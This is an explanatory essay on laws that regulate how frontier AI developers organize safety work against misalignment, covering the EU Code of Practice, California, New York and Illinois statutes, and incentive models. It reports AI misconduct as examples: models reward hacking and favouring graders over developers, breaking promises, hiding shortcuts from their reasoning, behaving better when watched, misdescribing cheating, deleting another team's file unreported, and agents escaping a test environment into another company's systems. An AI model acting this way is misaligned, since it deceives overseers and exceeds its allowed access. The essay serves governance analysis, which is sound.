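# Organizational requirements in place of technical safeguards against AI misalignment

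## Why regulate the organization when the technical problem is unsolved

An organizational requirement is a legal duty about how an AI developer staffs, governs and manages itself. The law may require a company to employ people who look for dangerous faults in its models, have its directors oversee that work, record the findings, or pass warnings to someone who can act on them. The company still decides how to build the model. Several laws and bills now place such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. One reason is that nobody yet knows which technical method would keep a model from becoming misaligned.

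Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) lists it among four main areas of risk from advanced AI and distinguishes it from misuse, where a person has the harmful aim and the system carries it out. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a harmless case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a model still in training for a random odd number, but stray data beside the request indicated that an automatic grader would reward even numbers. The model chose an even number in its written reasoning and answered 4. A more serious case occurred in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to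 InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

A technical safeguard acts on the model or on the systems around it. For example, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method, developed with the evaluation group Apollo Research, that aims to make models less prone to "scheming", or appearing aligned while pursuing something else. An organizational safeguard acts on people, for example by changing what managers decide. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes an internal council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer, that reviews the company's research and projects. A law obliging every frontier developer to have such a council would be an organizational requirement.

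### What a technical rule would need

A technical rule against misalignment would need a design known to work, a test of whether a given system meets it, and a hazard that will behave next year as it does now. A building code can require a certain construction for fire doors because all three exist for fire. Laboratories have burned such doors and timed how long they held, inspectors can check a given door against the design, and fire does not change from year to year.

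*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what a technical rule might look like: "models must be fine-tuned using reinforcement learning from human feedback". In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely; in this variant, the scores are based on people's judgments. The rule is clear and an inspector could enforce it, but it would miss a good deal of what matters now, because developers also train their models heavily on coding and similar tasks that are graded automatically. A company could follow the rule exactly and still introduce misalignment at another stage of training.

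Højmark and colleagues give reason to think that this happens. Their question, which they set out in full in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), was whether training by reward teaches a model to do what its developers want or to do what its grader rewards. Ordinarily one cannot tell, because the two coincide whenever the grader rewards the right thing. So the researchers forced them apart. They took a model and trained two copies of it further on thousands of invented documents (memos, news articles, academic papers). One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents had the two the other way round. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it could not finish without that tool. The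 measure is a simple difference:

gap = (how often the model breaks its promise when the grader wants the task finished and the leadership wants honesty) − (how often it does so when their wishes are reversed)

A model that followed its developers would show a negative gap. The researchers tested checkpoints (copies saved at different points) from one training run of OpenAI's o3 model. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first condition and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 points. A late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. A second test, in which the model could get ahead only by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. The drift also appeared where nothing moral was at stake. Across four checkpoints and 14 sets of coding tasks, later models increasingly sided with the grader on matters such as whether to use single or double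 quotation marks. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership.

Højmark and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their evidence. It comes from a single run of one family of models, without safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used. The tasks were mostly short. The rise was smaller on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, and doubtful in some comparisons. Still, the mechanism they propose is general. Attending to the grader increases reward in almost any training environment, so more training by reward should produce more of it. Training against the bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader now rewards. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware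 of its graders.

This problem affects the test as well as the method. A model that does what the grader rewards will do well on an alignment test, and its score will look like that of an aligned model.

One might object that the newest models cheat very little, so developers must have found something that works. This objection has considerable merit. In December 2026 the AI security firm Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models resort to "reward hacking", which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini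 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered the findings under the line "The end of reward hacking?"

A gap that wide is very unlikely to be noise, and some developers are evidently doing something right, but it is less clear what the low scores measure. InternetUA reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1% in the same comparison. A month earlier, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it and found that it took the shortcut 34% of the time. The rate fell to 7% when a line added at the top of the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. On a wider set of environments, Opus 5.5 cheated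 about three times as often as Fable 5.2, although Gray Swan gave the two the same score. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions so convincingly that the cheating at first looked like an error by the graders. The work took a few days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is reason enough to hesitate before writing a pass mark into law.

The third condition, stability, is probably the furthest off. Much of the monitoring of AI agents now relies on reading their written reasoning, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer, and a legislator might reasonably want to require this. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a September report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that allows it to operate outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. To the extent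 that it does, monitors required to read the reasoning would have less to read. Tests also become outdated. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

### When the visible sign improves and the problem does not

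A legislator who accepts all this might settle for having developers watch for signs of misalignment and reduce them. A small training run at Google, which belonged to no production model, illustrates what can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, so that training punished the model for mentioning a shortcut as well as for taking one. According to a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features of its solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

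If the rise in those features fairly reflects the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1) during a run in which the most visible indicator improved by more than half. In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the thoughts, and the mentions stayed about constant. This suggests that the penalty was the cause, although two small runs are not enough to establish how large the effect would be elsewhere.

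Leaving a model's reasoning out of the penalty may not be enough either. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from the MATS training programme, describes toy experiments that penalised only the final answer. When training punished a model for admitting in its answer to a certain form of cheating, the admission disappeared from its reasoning too.

A company acting in good faith can thus satisfy a rule aimed at a visible sign of misalignment while making the problem harder to see. An inspector who counted mentions of cheating would have passed Google's run. Schuett and colleagues allow that some requirements could already take the form of specific rules, and a ban on penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning may well be a good one. But Google already avoids this practice, and the penalty in its run was accidental. A ban helps only if somebody at the company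 checks whether it is being obeyed, has time to compare what the model did with what it wrote, and can get a faulty run stopped. A law can regulate these features of an organization.

### Four kinds of requirement

Requirements on staffing and authority concern the safety team, the staff whose main job is to find and reduce risks from the developer's models. They are meant to change who takes part in decisions to release a model, whether to the public or for use inside the company, and how much power those people have. A safety team needs computing time to detect a rise in the share of silent shortcuts, and detecting it does little good if the project's manager can overrule the finding without giving a reason.

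Board oversight is meant to change what directors know and what they are accountable for. Managers who run a training programme face deadlines and competition. Directors are less exposed to these pressures, and a duty to ask about misalignment at least makes it harder for them to claim later that they were not told about it.

Written records should let someone else check the work later. In the Google case, the useful record would show which penalties applied to which parts of the model's output. In the o3 case, the useful record was the saved checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues could not have compared early checkpoints with later ones if OpenAI had kept only the finished model.

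Escalation means passing a warning to someone with the power to act on it, by a set route and within a set time. It is meant to change what happens after an engineer notices something odd, when the easiest course is to mention it to a colleague and carry on. It depends heavily on the other requirements, because someone competent has to raise the warning with someone who has authority.

Whether organizational requirements lower the risk is disputed. The optimistic view is that they can reduce harm well before anyone solves the technical problem. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators can judge whether a practice is adequate more easily than they can prescribe one in detail. They would therefore begin with broad principles under close supervision and add specific rules as knowledge improves. Singer, Bateman and colleagues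 (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that legislating early may entrench policies that do not work, while waiting leaves society exposed. They propose to let companies design and disclose their own risk management and have government bodies verify the claims, which would produce evidence for better laws later. Scholars of regulation call this general approach management-based regulation.

Sceptics expect paper compliance, in which a company files the required documents and otherwise works as before. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and they warn that specific rules encourage a box-ticking attitude. A duty to appoint an officer or file a plan is very easy to meet in that spirit. A published plan need not even mention misalignment. Cheng observes that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out some of the company's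 highest-priority goals, contained no goal for alignment. Paper compliance also resembles the behaviour in the o3 experiment, since managers who learn what an inspector reads may start working to satisfy the inspector. Even if a company acts in good faith, a well-staffed safety team with a direct line to the board still has to judge the model with the tests that exist. If those tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves well because a grader is watching, the team may have no warning to pass on.

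## What current laws and proposals require of developers' organizations

A law can require a developer to adopt a particular organizational structure, such as a board committee that oversees risk. It can also require the developer to publish whatever arrangements it has, and to follow what it published. Suppose a company's head of product is also responsible for monitoring the risks of its models. A structural rule could forbid this. A disclosure rule would only require the company to publish the arrangement, and an adherence rule would matter only if the company had promised to keep the two jobs apart.

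California, New York and Illinois mainly require developers to describe their practices and follow what they have described. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to requiring a particular organizational structure, but no company has to sign it.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including loss of control over a model. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to meet these duties. The eighth commitment in its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

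The Code divides responsibility into four roles. Oversight means supervising the company's process for managing risk. Ownership means managing the risks themselves, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping with and monitoring that process. Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the process is adequate.

A signatory may distribute these roles to suit its own structure, but the Code describes one arrangement that it presumes sufficient unless shown otherwise. A board committee or an independent council is responsible for oversight. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product development. A chief audit executive or equivalent provides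 assurance, with the help of an internal audit unit. Smaller companies may use a simpler arrangement, such as a single board member in place of the committee.

The requirement to separate monitoring from product development is the most definite organizational rule in any of these texts. It would exclude the head of product in the example above, presumably because an executive whose launch date depends on a risk assessment is badly placed to supervise it.

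The rule on resources is looser. A signatory's management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power in amounts "appropriate" to the risk, but the commitment contains no figures. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI developers (Kodama and Chen, 2026), an appendix to the Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before its release, along with adequate computing power and staff. Comparing what a model did with what it wrote takes time, so this recommendation could help a safety team considerably if the company follows it.

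For risk culture, the Code only gives examples of good signs, so a company that lacks one of them has not necessarily broken the Code. The examples include leaders explaining the company's safety framework to staff, employees being able to challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Another is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so. Such surveys would give some evidence of how people in the company behave, which a written policy cannot.

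A signatory's framework must describe how the company has allocated responsibility for risk. At least every 12 months after releasing a model, the company must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The assessment must cover any lapses and the reasons for them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives the framework without redactions.

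Signing the Code is voluntary, and adhering to it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. Kodama and Chen note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the signatories and that Meta declined. A company that declines must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's requirements, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signatories can also depart from the Code's model arrangement. European law therefore does not strictly require any developer to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer, but a developer without them has to explain why its own arrangement is good enough.

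How demanding that explanation will be depends on the regulator. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began on August 2, 2026, include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The experts who chaired the code's drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they called for an AI safety unit of 100 people and warned that the AI Office's staff, though exceptional, were few and constantly facing urgent deadlines. A small office can read a dozen companies' frameworks, but it will find it harder to judge whether each company has given its safety teams "appropriate"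 resources.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main organizational duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. The full text of the ninth is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes."

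The clause on internal governance requires nothing more, but the framework must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the company manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

A company that left governance out of its framework would probably be in breach, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish "a compliant document". It is much less clear whether a short, uninformative passage would also be a breach, since the statute sets no minimum for what the practices must be or how fully the company must describe them. Singer and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces as it begins to implement the law.

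The law constrains developers mainly by requiring them to follow their own frameworks. For example, if a developer's published framework says a safety committee will review every release, the developer must carry out those reviews. Failing to comply with the framework carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

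However, the developer decides what to promise, and it has a reason to keep its commitments vague, because precise ones are easier to break. It can also withdraw a commitment without anyone's approval, although it must publish any materially changed framework and its justification within 30 days. A developer that had promised to separate risk monitoring from product development could legally merge the two jobs if it met this requirement. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, which has some value when customers, journalists and legislators are paying attention.

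A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, roughly the smallest to which these duties apply. Penalties for repeated violations could add up, but the embarrassment of a lawsuit is likely to deter the largest developers more than the money.

SB 53 mandates one structure outright, an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on risk, with quarterly reports to officers and directors. Otherwise the legislature seems to have had modest expectations. It says in its findings that it intends to create more transparency, and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

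The law also covers only part of misalignment. Its framework duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. Silent shortcuts in a training run fall far below the threshold, although they may be an early sign of a more serious problem.

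The duty to report incidents has similar limits. California's definition would cover an event like the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face if a loss of control caused death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk materialized. It would also cover a model that deceived its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to elicit it. A break-in that hurt nobody might well meet none of these conditions. The European Code has a lower threshold, requiring a signatory to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days.

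### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment brought the law close to California's. It adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

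The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on internal governance word for word but introduces it with slightly different wording. A California framework "describes" how the developer approaches each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles it. The words "in detail" give the state a basis for rejecting a one-sentence answer. They require the company to be more specific about its existing arrangement, but not to improve it. The added detail may still help, because the company must comply with what it publishes, and breaches of a specific promise are easier to prove.

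New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the Act and make rules. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file with the office to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must list the company's main owners and name three contact persons, one of whom must be responsible for inquiries from the authorities. The contacts need not have any authority over safety. A company that wants to report on the risks of its internal use less often than quarterly needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it can specify another reasonable schedule itself.

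The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follows the same model. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A Senate amendment to the bill repeats California's internal governance clause word for word, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, which summarizes the bill as both chambers passed it, still lists internal governance among the subjects of the framework.

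Illinois also requires large developers to undergo an independent third-party audit every year from January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The law is the first in the United States to require this, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audits as compliance audits. They should make developers take adherence more seriously. An auditor can ask for the minutes of a committee the developer promised to hold, whereas in California an outsider may never learn that the committee did not meet unless an employee reports it.

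But a compliance audit doesn't assess whether the company's commitments are adequate. If a company commits to very little in its framework, an auditor may truthfully find that it complied. The audit could even add to the pressure to use vague language, since the company could fail its annual audit on any precise commitment.

### Proposals for stronger rules

California may change its approach. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a review he had ordered in September. Under these proposals, the state rather than the companies would set baseline standards that every AI company must follow, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also have to develop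 verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

These recommendations are not yet law, though Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January. As summarized by the governor's office, they contain little about how companies should be organized. A shutdown protocol needs people with the authority to use it, and verification might test whether they can. But the main proposals don't cover the size of a safety team, its place in the company, or the duties of directors. The change in who sets the standards could matter more in the long run, because a state with power to set a baseline could include organizational requirements that a company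 could not remove by editing its own framework.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026, proposes federal rules for developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would have to publish a safety framework, as under the state laws, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for its content and could not later lower the level of protection. The proposal explicitly lists misalignment among the risks that every framework must address.

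The blueprint distinguishes "compliance assurance", which checks whether the company follows its framework, from "adequacy assurance", which checks whether the framework is good enough. Government examiners would do both at first, and would never delegate adequacy assurance. One team would test the models. Another would examine the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve permanently supervises the largest banks. ARI sensibly wants both teams because tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and nobody reacted, and an examination can reveal that nobody ran the tests.

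The blueprint requires each developer to name an officer responsible for maintaining and implementing the framework. The regulator can hold this officer to account, but the blueprint does not give the officer power to stop a release. Instead, the framework must state the conditions for stopping. If people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI proposes that development or deployment halt until they resolve the dispute.

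The other part concerns AI systems that carry out AI research. Developers would report every quarter on how far they have automated their research and how much of the automated work a human examined. ARI's test of meaningful oversight includes whether the volume and speed of the output still allow a supervisor to assess each action, and whether the supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe. This is close to a measure of staffing, because if automated work grows tenfold and the number of reviewers stays the same, the share of outputs that a human has examined should fall. The regulator would see that drop within a quarter, but could not detect it from a headcount alone. The reported share would still need some checking, because it would not show how carefully people looked.

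Congress has its own proposals, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three, each of which would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act would grant that power without setting binding federal safety standards for developers. The MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before an advanced model is released. These powers concern releases more than management. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to an organizational requirement because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

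### The instruments side by side

In the table, "own choice" means the law leaves the matter to the company's framework, which the company must then follow. A dash means the proposal, or the governor's summary of it, includes no specific duty.

| Instrument | Staffing and authority | Board role | Written records | Escalation | Outside checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary; enforcement since August 2026) | "Appropriate" resources; model arrangement separates risk monitoring from product work | Model arrangement has a risk committee or independent council | Framework; model reports; incident records for five years | Internal channels as a sign of good culture; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | External evaluators for most new models; AI Office | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
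| California SB 53 (in force) | Own choice | Own choice, but directors receive staff warnings quarterly | Framework; release reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Anonymous channel; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Own choice | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Own choice, described "in detail" | Own choice, described "in detail" | As in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | Incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Own choice; state office can make rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
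| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Own choice | Own choice | Framework; release reports; summaries of internal-use risk | Confidential channel; incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Unconfirmed |
| California recommendations (November 2026) | – | – | Wider incident reporting | Shutdown protocols | Independent testing at all stages | – |
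| ARI blueprint (August 2026) | Named officer; reports on human review | – | Framework; quarterly filings on automated research | Prompt incident reports; protection for whistleblowers | Permanent government examination | Set by statute, amount open |

### What no law yet demands

The California and New York laws set no minimum number of safety staff, require no particular qualifications for them and reserve no share of computing power for their work. Neither gives a safety officer a veto over a release. A developer could comply with a safety team of three people who report to the head of product, if it described this truthfully and did not promise anything better in its framework. The Illinois law appears to be no different. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the law's most notable additions to the common model as the audit, stronger duties on internal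 whistleblower reports and a ban on local AI rules, none of which concerns the size or power of a safety team.

The European Code goes further on both points but sets no firm rule on either. It requires companies to provide staff and computing power, but specifies only that the amount be "appropriate". If a signatory does not find a model's risks acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This works somewhat like a veto, but the company itself makes the finding, and the commitment on responsibilities does not settle whose judgment prevails if the chief executive and the chief risk officer disagree about whether a model is safe enough.

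## When requiring good management works and when firms go through the motions

A law that leaves this much to the developer can only work as well as the developer's choices. Regulators have taken the same risk with food, chemicals and pollution. The standard theory of when this approach works comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which divides a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and classifies rules by the stage at which the government intervenes.

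Technology-based rules require a specific action, such as fitting a particular filter to a chimney. Performance-based rules set a standard for the output, such as a limit on emissions, and let the firm decide how to meet it. Management-based rules govern planning and require the firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, train its staff, monitor the results and correct what goes wrong. For AI, a technology-based rule might prescribe a training method, and a performance-based rule might cap how often a model deceives people in a test. A management-based rule might require the developer to investigate how its training could produce deception and decide what to do about it.

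Disclosure laws like California's are a borderline case of management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer count a duty to disclose as an elementary form of it if the duty is meant to make managers more aware of the harm their firm may cause. They focus on forms that also require the firm to build procedures on what it has learned.

The main reason to require good management instead of specific safeguards is that people who run a process usually know more about its dangers than an inspector does. They can look for the cheapest remedy or invent a better one, and they may comply more willingly with rules they wrote themselves. But a firm has no particular motive to spend money on other people's safety, or to tell the government what it knows.

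### Two conditions, applied to alignment

According to Coglianese and Lazer, the case for management-based rules is strongest when the government cannot easily measure the output it cares about, and when firms or their technologies vary too much for one method to suit them all. If the output were easy to measure, a performance standard would give firms just as much freedom and be easier to enforce. If all firms worked in the same stable way, the government could find a good method once and prescribe it.

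Alignment easily meets the measurement condition. The public wants to avoid harm from misaligned systems, but an inspector cannot grade a company by counting serious accidents that are rare or have not happened yet. Chemical safety has the same problem. In food safety, inspectors could not detect bacteria by looking at carcasses and smelling them, and some meat had to ship before the laboratory results came back. Alignment tests have a further weakness that tests for bacteria do not, because some AI models behave better when there are signs that someone is grading them.

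An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that a test before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. Regulators can sometimes calculate an output from an input instead of measuring it, as with carbon dioxide emissions. For AI, the obvious input is the computing power used in training, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that it is an increasingly poor guide to a model's capabilities and risks.

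It is less clear whether AI developers meet the variety condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of frontier developers in the United States at five to ten, while the US rule on managing hazardous chemicals that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, from pharmaceutical plants to public wastewater works. An agency could come to know ten AI companies well, which would be impossible with that many facilities.

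Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), nevertheless make variety central to their case for regulating AI in this way. Much of the variety they describe is in how people use AI, for example in cars, social media feeds and hiring software. These differences matter less for misalignment, which in a frontier model is likely to arise in training, before anyone has put the model to a particular use. Their point about training is more relevant. They note that developers can arrange and tune a neural network in many ways, and that slight changes to the data can alter how it behaves.

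The stronger part of the argument is that the technology changes over time. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, which reasoned before answering and did better when given more computing time per question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A law that prescribed the best alignment method of early 2024 would probably have aged about as badly.

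The case for management-based alignment rules is mostly that alignment is hard to measure and the technology changes quickly. The small number of firms weakens one reason for the approach but makes it considerably easier to run. Canadian regulators approve fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration, which Coglianese and Lazer call "resource-starved", checks them afterwards. An office responsible for ten developers could read every plan before the developer acted on it, and would have time to argue about the contents.

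### Whether a firm will look, and act on what it finds

These conditions show only that other kinds of rule would probably do worse. To work out whether firms would plan properly, Coglianese and Lazer use a model with two stages. The firm first decides whether to plan, and then, knowing what the plan would involve, whether to carry it out. Four quantities matter:

- **Cp** is the cost of planning, which the firm knows in advance.
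- **M** is the firm's payoff from acting on the plan, after costs. It can be negative, and the firm learns it only by planning.
- **P1** is the expected penalty for not planning.
- **P2** is the expected penalty for planning but not acting.

An expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a firm thinks it has a one-in-five chance of paying a $10 million fine, the expected penalty is $2 million.

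It is easiest to start from the second stage. A firm that has planned will act if M is greater than −P2, in other words if acting costs less than the penalty for inaction. At the first stage the firm doesn't know M, so it averages over what it might find. It plans if

P1 > Cp − E[max(M, −P2)]

Here max(M, −P2) is the better of the firm's two options once it knows M, and E means the average over the possible findings. The right-hand side is the net expected cost of looking.

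Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four scenarios, according to whether planning looks worthwhile beforehand and whether acting turns out to pay. In Scenario A both are true, and no mandate is needed. The European Union's voluntary scheme for environmental management relies on this, on the theory that pollution often indicates an inefficient process. (Some firms may still join for the publicity and change very little.)

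In Scenario B, planning looks like a waste of money to the firm, but carrying out the plan would be profitable, so the government only has to penalise firms that do not plan. Massachusetts designed its Toxics Use Reduction Act this way, requiring firms to plan how they could use fewer toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plans. Inspectors can check mainly for effort, such as whether the firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards, because a firm that stands to gain from what it learns has little reason to hide it.

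In Scenario C, the firm expects planning to save it money but then finds that acting on its findings would cost it money. The government therefore has to penalise inaction, which can discourage the firm from looking for problems in the first place. Coglianese and Lazer imagine a firm that has a 10% chance of discovering a process that saves $1 million, and so will spend up to $100,000 on looking. They then add a 10% chance of discovering something that the regulator would force the firm to fix for $2 million. The expected payoff falls to minus $100,000, so the firm stops looking. If it has already looked, it has a reason to conceal what it found.

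They think Scenario D, where firms gain from neither planning nor acting, is probably the most common. Food safety is an example, because contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant and the firm responsible may never bear the cost. The government therefore has to enforce both the planning and the action.

Alignment work probably falls into all four scenarios. A developer has more private interest in alignment than a factory has in a clean river, since few customers want an agent that deletes other people's files. Much of the work therefore belongs in Scenario A or B. The faults that worry legislators most are more likely to belong in D, because they may be expensive to investigate and fix, while much of the harm would fall on outsiders. Nobody can be sure which scenario applies until someone has investigated.

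### An illustrative alignment investigation

In a hypothetical example, a developer is considering a $10 million investigation into whether its newest model is misaligned. The investigation has a 70% chance of finding a fix worth $5 million to the firm, perhaps because it makes the model more reliable. Otherwise, it finds a serious fault whose repair would delay the release and cost the firm $200 million.

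If there were no penalty for inaction, the firm would make the profitable fix and ignore the costly one. Its expected gain from the findings is 0.7 × $5 million, or $3.5 million, so investigating costs a net $6.5 million. The firm investigates only if P1 is higher than that.

Now suppose the law also punishes firms that find a fault and leave it, with an expected penalty of $50 million. This is far less than the $200 million repair, so the firm would still skip the repair and accept the penalty. But looking for faults now carries a 30% chance of losing $50 million, which adds $15 million to the cost of looking. If the expected penalty were $250 million, the firm would make the repair, and the cost of looking would rise to $66.5 million.

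| Expected penalty for inaction (P2) | If the firm finds the serious fault | Investigates only if P1 exceeds | Prefers a real investigation to a sham only if the expected penalty for faking exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Ignores it | $6.5m | $6m |
| $50m | Ignores it and accepts the penalty | $21.5m | $21m |
| $250m | Repairs it | $66.5m | $66m |

Punishing inaction thus makes the firm less willing to look, and a moderate penalty is the worst choice in this example because it makes looking more expensive without getting the serious fault repaired. Each dollar of P2 adds 30 cents to the cost of looking until P2 reaches $200 million. Beyond that point the cost stops rising, because the firm would rather repair the fault than pay the penalty. A legislature that wants the repair therefore has to set P2 above $200 million and P1 above $66.5 million. If it raised P2 to $250 million but left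 P1 at $30 million, a firm that would otherwise have investigated would no longer do so, and the public would lose the cheap fixes as well.

### When a sham is cheaper

Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise to avoid costly but effective plans. Their model does not include this option, but it is easy to add. Suppose the developer can conduct a sham investigation for $0.5 million. It runs a few tests that it expects its AI model to pass and writes a report with no findings that require action. It avoids P1 because it appears to have planned, and P2 because it has not ignored any findings.

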